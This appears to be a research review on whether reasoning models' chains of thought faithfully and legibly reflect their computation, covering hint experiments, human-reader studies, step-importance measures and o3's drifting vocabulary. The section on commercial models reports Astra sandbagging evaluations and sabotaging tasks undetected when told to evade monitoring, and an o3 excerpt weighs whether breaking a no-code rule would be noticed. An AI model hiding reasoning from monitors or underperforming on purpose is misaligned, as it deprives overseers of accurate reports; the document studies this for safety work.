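Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not explain an answer, partly because it can omit hints the model used. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this argument confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since any short account of a parallel computation leaves things out.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result: in three small Llama and Gemma models, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then ran other tests on the chains that didn't mention the hint. When they replaced a chain with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. They also retrained the models to forget one written step at a time. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test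 this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the chain written without the hint, and cₕ the chain written with the hint but silent about it. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

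indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the chain generated without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but use the chain generated with it. If the hinted answer becomes more likely even without the hint present, the chain must have carried some of the hint's influence.

With a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three data sets. The direct effect was generally the larger of the two when metadata gave the answer away, but the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a black square beside the correct option in the worked examples. Results were less consistent for Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, whose chains of thought made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in the metadata.

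These results count against the view that silent chains are always written to justify an already fixed answer. They don't show that such chains are good explanations. If the professor's opinion biases the argument towards C and the argument then leads the model to answer C, the text helped produce the answer, but a reader still can't tell why the argument favoured C. Claude 3.5 Haiku's chain for the cosine problem had the same defect.

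Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. For the Gemma model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 chains. They take this as a sign that the chains that left out the hint were merely incomplete. This is weak evidence, because a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its chains would have a 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. Someone who reads one chain would still find nothing about the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, the chance should rise with k for every kind of hint, whereas it stayed nearly flat for metadata and black squares in the small models. But random mentions would also give a nearly flat result if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

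They also acknowledge that only 36% of the chains their judge marked as disclosing a hint did so, and that it found only 31% of the chains that did. They repeated the tests with dots and forgotten steps on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

According to Young, the research organisation METR offered a different defence of chains of thought in 2025, arguing that they can be informative even when they are unfaithful. If a model is about to delete a customer's files, a chain that lists the files is useful to a supervisor, even if it would fail a hint test because it omits the remark that prompted the deletion.

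A chain of thought that doesn't mention a cue is incomplete but can still be valid, because an omission is not a false step. Similarly, an exam candidate who glimpses a neighbour's answer may still write out working in which each line follows from the one before.

Checking an argument is more likely to expose a hint's influence when the hint is wrong. Young's hints all pointed to wrong options, and valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion. So if the answer key is correct, any chain that argues for the hinted option contains a mistake, which a careful grader could find without knowing about the hint. When a hint points to the right option, every line can be true and valid, and the text may show no trace of the hint's influence. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful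 hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. This was a single model, but it mostly failed to acknowledge the hints that would be hardest to detect by checking the argument.

### The newest commercial models

The leading companies keep their models' raw chains private, so outsiders depend mainly on what the developers report. Developers tend to report monitorability rather than disclosure rates. These measures can differ because a chain can leave out many influences and still let a monitor, usually another language model, notice that something is wrong.

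OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower monitorability across most output lengths.

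OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety and security rules less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that models depend less on the text when a question is easy for them. But the tests show what Astra can do when told to, and they don't measure how often its chains omit an influence in ordinary use.

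Models may also become able to do more reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token, allowing more successive operations between written tokens. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow the reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that the loops made Astra itself harder to monitor. One critic, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

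## Whether people can read a chain of thought correctly

Keeping chains of thought readable only helps if readers understand them correctly. A chain can look like ordinary English while its sentences serve a different purpose than a reader would guess. It can also look so odd that the reader can't tell whether it means anything. Ordinary-looking text may be the more serious problem, since readers see no reason to be careful with it.

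### Which sentence a later one depended on

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how the sentences of a chain depend on one another. They established the right answers by experiment. They deleted one earlier sentence from a chain, left the rest alone, and had the model write a later sentence again. If q is the question, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences so far and M gives the model's next sentence, then sentence t depends on sentence i if

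M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ with sᵢ left out)

where ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The model always picked its most probable token, so chance could not account for a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 10, and the researchers used only clear cases, with ratings of at most 2 or at least 8. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply have written it again.

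The chains came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 easy GSM8K problems that both models could solve. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a chain up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. Participants also saw what the model wrote in place of the target after that deletion. High scorers earned a bonus.

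Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no detectable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right 40% of the time, or 42% according to the paper's abstract. The most popular choice was also right on 40% of all 50 questions, so stronger agreement did not indicate greater accuracy.

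Participants scored 37.8% on R1's chains and 20.9% on Qwen3's. They would have scored about 25% by guessing, so something in Qwen3's text seems to have led them to choose the wrong sentence. With only about 25 questions per model, though, a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

### What steers the text and what supports the conclusion

One question from the test helps to explain the low scores. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to calculate how far he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restates the problem, including the length of a sprint, and many readers would choose it. The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model's next sentence began with what to find first.

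A reader who chose the restatement would have been right about where 60 appears in the chain. Deleting the restatement made no difference because the model could still get 60 from the question. The "Hmm" sentence contains no information about sprints, but it affected what came next by marking a change of approach. The test therefore measures which sentences influence the later text, whereas someone following an argument looks for the sentences that support its conclusion. In the derivation of 17 × 6, the line "60 + 42 = 102" depends logically on "7 × 6 = 42", even if the model would have written "60 + 42 = 102" without that step.

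The result is good evidence that people can't tell by reading which sentences influence a model's writing, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the argument. The problems were also so easy that most of the deletions probably affected wording rather than the final answer. Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that participants could concentrate on the links between sentences, and they expect the same result in other subjects.

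They also conclude that reasoning models are a new kind of language user, with very different rules from people. Supporting that conclusion would require a comparison with human writing. Researchers could give many people a half-finished solution, with or without a particular sentence, and ask them to write the next line. Readers might also do badly at predicting what people write after "let me break this down".

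### How much a step changes the odds

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures a step by its effect on the final answer. Let s be the question and all the steps so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a certain final answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability once a is in place. The importance of the step is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

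In reinforcement learning terms, this quantity is the advantage of a. It is the change in expected reward from adding the step, if the reward is 1 for reaching that answer and 0 otherwise. In most of the experiments, that answer is the one the model originally gave, whether right or wrong.

The researchers estimated both probabilities by restarting the model 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. Suppose 20 of the continuations from before the step reach the original answer, and 35 of those from after it do. The step's advantage is then 35/50 − 20/50, or 0.3. The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it shifted the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction.

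In a chain on a geometry problem, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which had no effect on its final answer. Much later it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." This led it to find a sign error, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. According to the paper, a reader can't tell from the text alone which remark mattered more. That is a slight exaggeration, since the second remark names a specific place to look, but people often make specific suggestions that lead nowhere.

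Consequential steps made up only about 2% of all steps in the main experiments, which used a small Qwen3 model with its long reasoning mode switched off. The researchers then checked whether a reader could find these steps, using language models as readers instead of people. This is still relevant to how chains are used because, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, chains are increasingly used between models, for example when one model monitors another or when a smaller model learns from a larger one's chains.

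Models that were only told to rate each step did poorly. The best of them scored about a ninth of what was achievable on the familiar problem sets. The researchers also trained models for the task, using problems where they had already measured every step. The table shows how often these trained critics were right about the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest. The last column gives a cautious estimate of the best possible score, which is below 100% because the measurements are noisy.

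| Final answer | Problem sets | Top-ranked steps that were consequential | Estimated best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Same as in training | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Wrong | New | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Right | Same as in training | 8–16% | 72% |
| Right | New | 18–29% | 56% |

The critics were much better at finding the consequential step when the model's answer was wrong than when it was right. Part of their success may have come from picking the line that stated the final answer, which they could do without understanding the rest. When this model went wrong, that line was often the consequential step, because the model hadn't been building towards its answer. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to notice than the step that made a solution work.

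The poor results on right answers are less surprising given that a step's advantage depends on how the model would have done on other attempts, which the text doesn't show. If a model gets 17 × 6 right every time, the step "7 × 6 = 42" has an advantage of zero, even though the argument needs it, because the model would have succeeded from any point. Similarly, a teacher reading a correct proof can tell which lines it relies on, but not which of them the student nearly missed. The paper makes the same distinction and concedes that its result may not be so surprising.

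It matters for anyone who uses a text-reading judge to decide which steps deserve credit in training, or to find the point where a model's answer became settled. The paper also reports repeating a hint test on 100 moral dilemmas. Without a hint, 58% of the chains contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that an expert favoured one side, only 15% did. So in most of the hinted chains, no single step changed the outcome much, including any step that mentioned the expert. Someone reading such a chain would see the model weighing considerations after the outcome was nearly settled.

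This experiment and the one with human readers both suggest that people have to rerun the model to find out which parts of a chain affect it, even when every sentence is clear.

### Gibberish from a faulty server

Some chains of thought are hard to read. A 2025 experiment on fourteen reasoning models seemed to show that many of them wrote illegible text. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each chain for illegibility. DeepSeek-R1's chains averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of them scored above 7. Some of the chains contained phrases such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" in the middle of a chemistry problem.

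DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can run the model, and many researchers pay a hosting company to do so. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the R1 part of the experiment with the same code but a different host. Both runs used 100 questions from GPQA Diamond and three chains per question. With the new host, the average score fell to 2.28 and no chain scored above 5.

The new host's copy of R1 was also more accurate, with an error rate of 28.8% compared with 40.3% for the original host's copy. On the questions where the original chains were least legible, the new copy's error rate was 48% and the original's was 78%. The most likely explanation is that the original host had set the model up badly, so that it sometimes produced random words and its reasoning strayed from the problem. The original experimenter found this explanation convincing and conceded that some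 of the experiment's conclusions lacked good evidence.

The author objected that gibberish might help a model more than writing nothing, even if clear text would help it more still. In a further check with 100 chains for each of 100 questions, legibility and accuracy had little relation overall, though they were related on some individual questions. The author also thought the results for Qwen models might depend less on the host, but wasn't confident of this.

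The scoring method also has problems. Only three of the new chains reached a score of 5, and GPT-4o gave one of them that score partly because readers might not know SMILES, a standard way of writing chemical structures as text. A chemist would have no trouble with it. The original author had also heard that GPT-4o gave high scores to text that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes limitations of language models as judges of legibility, and reports difficulties in getting open models to reproduce the illegible reasoning that people have seen in OpenAI's models.

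### o3's vocabulary

The best-known case of strange text that a faulty server can't explain comes from o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. In one excerpt OpenAI has published, o3 has been told not to use code, and its reasoning is about whether anyone would find out if it did. The excerpt includes the sentence "They can inspect vantage of conversation." A reader can guess that "vantage" means something like a view or a record. Other passages, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", are much harder to interpret.

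o3 used these words regularly. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in its chains as in ordinary web text. How often a reader would see the word also depends on how rare it is on the web. If it makes up one in ten million words there, 60,000 times that rate is six words in a thousand, which is about how often English writers use "this". The odd words were also more common when o3 answered science questions than in tests for deceptive behaviour, so it seems unlikely that their main purpose was to hide something.

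OpenAI described a less visible change in March 2026. Its researchers compared versions of o3 from different points in its training on difficult tasks, before any safety training. Early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", but later versions used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking or scoring the model's work, even when the task mentioned no checking or scoring. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this because the words look ordinary.

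The name "Redwood", from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, changed in a similar way. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to organisations such as Redwood Research. OpenAI's researchers point out that the model may not have been mistaken about the source, because it seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. In five of their tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". It sometimes used the name when bringing up similar tasks, which it may have made up. A reader who took the name literally would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model had a theory about who was testing it.

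A passage full of "disclaim" and "illusions" is the least likely of the odd wordings to mislead readers, because they can see that they don't understand it. A sentence about "watchers" makes sense as it stands, so someone applying the principle of charity might accept the apparent meaning and never look further.

### Notes written in a hurry

People who have read many chains of thought disagree about where their strangeness comes from. Some think it comes mostly from human writing. Some of the clearest evidence for this view comes from the chains that DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, produces when solving puzzles about the order of events with animal names.

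The DeepSeek model's chains of thought on these puzzles start in fairly complete sentences, but as they get longer, forms of the verb "to be" become rarer, spaces after commas disappear, and an occasional Chinese word appears, such as 至少 ("at least"). DeepSeek had penalised long chains in training and rewarded the model for keeping to one language. The obvious guess is that the penalty led the model to develop a compressed language, which will become harder to read with further training.

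If that guess is right, an invented language should need fewer tokens, because the penalty counts tokens. V3.2 shortens the animal names, but "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two. "Cat" and "Bird" are one token each, and so are "Ct" and "Bd", so none of these four abbreviations saves any tokens. One passage takes 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the words written in full.

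Abbreviations like these do save effort for a person writing by hand. They make sense if the model learned from notes that people wrote while solving problems, and copied the look of those notes as well as their brevity. The Chinese text sometimes contains typing errors that also point to human sources. In one chain, a model wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, instead of 也不知道, "also don't know". The last characters of both phrases are pronounced dào. A person typing Chinese on an ordinary keyboard spells out the sound and then picks a character from a list, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it must have learned this mistake from text that people typed.

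The abbreviations are good evidence against an efficient private code, at least in this model, but weaker evidence that the length penalty had no effect. Leaving out verbs saves tokens, so the penalty could have favoured a terse style as a whole, including some abbreviations that use a few extra tokens. The 92-token passage is also only one example.

The typing mistake shows where a phrase came from, but a phrase that came from people can still acquire a new use. "Watchers" is an ordinary English word, and o3 presumably learned it from human writing, like all its other words. People also can't always understand what another person wrote. Many can't even work out what they meant by a note they left on their own phone, in their own language.

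### Whether meanings drift by default

On the opposing view, training a model on right answers tends to change what its words mean unless developers prevent it. The reward depends on the answer, so the model can use "scoreboard" in a new sense without penalty, as long as its later steps use the word in the same way. Human communities keep their vocabulary fairly stable because people have to talk to one another, but a model doesn't have to talk to anyone in its chain of thought. OpenAI's comparison of successive versions of o3 is the best evidence for this view because it shows the changes as they happened.

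Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*, however, discusses the idea that people can read chains of thought mainly because models first learn to predict human language, and so start out using words as people do. Later training on right answers may or may not move models far from this ordinary usage. Nobody has published a general estimate of how far it moves them.

Sceptics point out that chains as strange as o3's are hard to find elsewhere. Models from DeepSeek, Google, xAI and several other developers mostly write in something close to ordinary English, and some are more capable than o3. OpenAI's GPT-5 models share some of o3's habits, but OpenAI may have trained them partly on o3's chains, so they may not be independent evidence. If this kind of training normally caused drift, it should also have appeared at other companies that made no effort to keep chains legible.

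The usual reply is that other companies may have influenced their models' chains, deliberately or by accident. For example, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that some of OpenAI's recent training runs were graded by language models that could see the chains of thought. Anthropic has also accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders. A grader that scores clear writing higher could then have rewarded clear chains without anyone intending it.

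This reply makes the claim about drift hard to test. If a strange chain is taken as evidence of drift and a clear one as evidence of hidden pressure, no chain from a commercial model could count against the claim. The effect of such pressure is also hard to predict. OpenAI used example chains in o3's safety training, and this seems to have made the text worse. Excerpts from before that training use odd words but mostly lack the long repetitions in the final version's chains, one of which contains the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row.

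o3 changed in at least two ways. Some words changed meaning while it was learning to solve hard problems, and the repetitions of "disclaim" and "illusions" mostly came later. Anyone who treats these as one change will find evidence for whichever explanation they prefer.

Experiments on open models avoid some of these difficulties because the researchers control the training. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes an experiment that gave further training on mathematics to small models that had learned from R1's chains. The researchers varied the penalty for departing from the original model's behavior, the length allowed, and the temperature, which controls how often a model picks an unlikely token. Several set-ups, especially those with a high temperature, produced models that were highly accurate but wrote nonsensical tokens.

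This fits a more mundane explanation, that some strange text is left over from training. Sampling at a high temperature puts random tokens into a chain, and a model that reaches the right answer anyway still gets its reward, so nothing teaches it to remove them. Another small experiment, on the open model QwQ-32B, points the same way. Given complete chains to answer from, the model did better with the less legible ones, but the advantage disappeared once the researcher controlled for chain length. The extra length may have helped by letting the model do more computation, as rows of dots do on some tasks.

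Evidence on mixing languages is similarly inconclusive. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language made R1 perform worse, which suggests that switching between English and Chinese helped. Other researchers have found that models solve logic problems more accurately when they don't switch. Even if switching helps, the mixture isn't a new language, since bilingual people often mix languages in their notes.

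### How to tell the explanations apart

Shorthand, drift and residue predict different results when someone edits the text and lets the model continue. The table shows the main predictions. "Changed" means the model's later steps or its answer differ more often than they would if the model were run again without the edit.

| Edit to the strange passage | Human shorthand | Drifted meaning | Useless residue |
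|---|---|---|---|
| Write it out in full, with every word in its ordinary sense | Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged |
| Replace each odd word with its suspected new meaning | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Replace the whole passage with dots | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |

Suppose a sentence in o3's chain of thought expresses worry about "the watchers". A researcher could replace the word with "the onlookers" in some runs and "the graders" in others. If the model continues as before with "graders" but not with "onlookers", the word has drifted from its ordinary meaning. If neither replacement changes what the model does, and replacing the whole sentence with dots doesn't either, the sentence probably had no effect on what followed. For V3.2's puzzles, the researcher would change "Dg" to "Dog" throughout and restore the missing verbs. If the model then continues as before, but fails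 when dots replace the notes, the notes were shorthand that a person could learn to read.

The dots should take up as many tokens as the passage they replace. Deleting the passage would also remove the computation the model does while processing it, so accuracy might drop even if the meaning of the words didn't matter.

The tests need hard questions. On an easy one, the model will reach the same answer however the researcher changes the text, so all of the text will look like residue with no effect on the answer. The model may also work out the missing information from the question, as it could when someone altered a line in the derivation of 17 × 6. Running the model many times from each version, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* does, would show smaller effects that a single run would miss.

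Any edit also produces text that the model would not have written, and this alone might disrupt its output. Researchers could check this by rewriting some clear passages to the same extent. If those edits change the output just as much, the result is little evidence about the strange words.

A single chain may well contain all three kinds of text, so it would be better to run these tests on particular words and passages than on whole models. Outsiders can do this with DeepSeek V3.2 and other open models. For o3 and its successors they would need OpenAI's help, because the tests require the full chain and the ability to restart the model partway through it. OpenAI also has the earlier versions of its models, and comparing how each version uses a word is so far the only method known to have detected the change in the meaning of "watchers".
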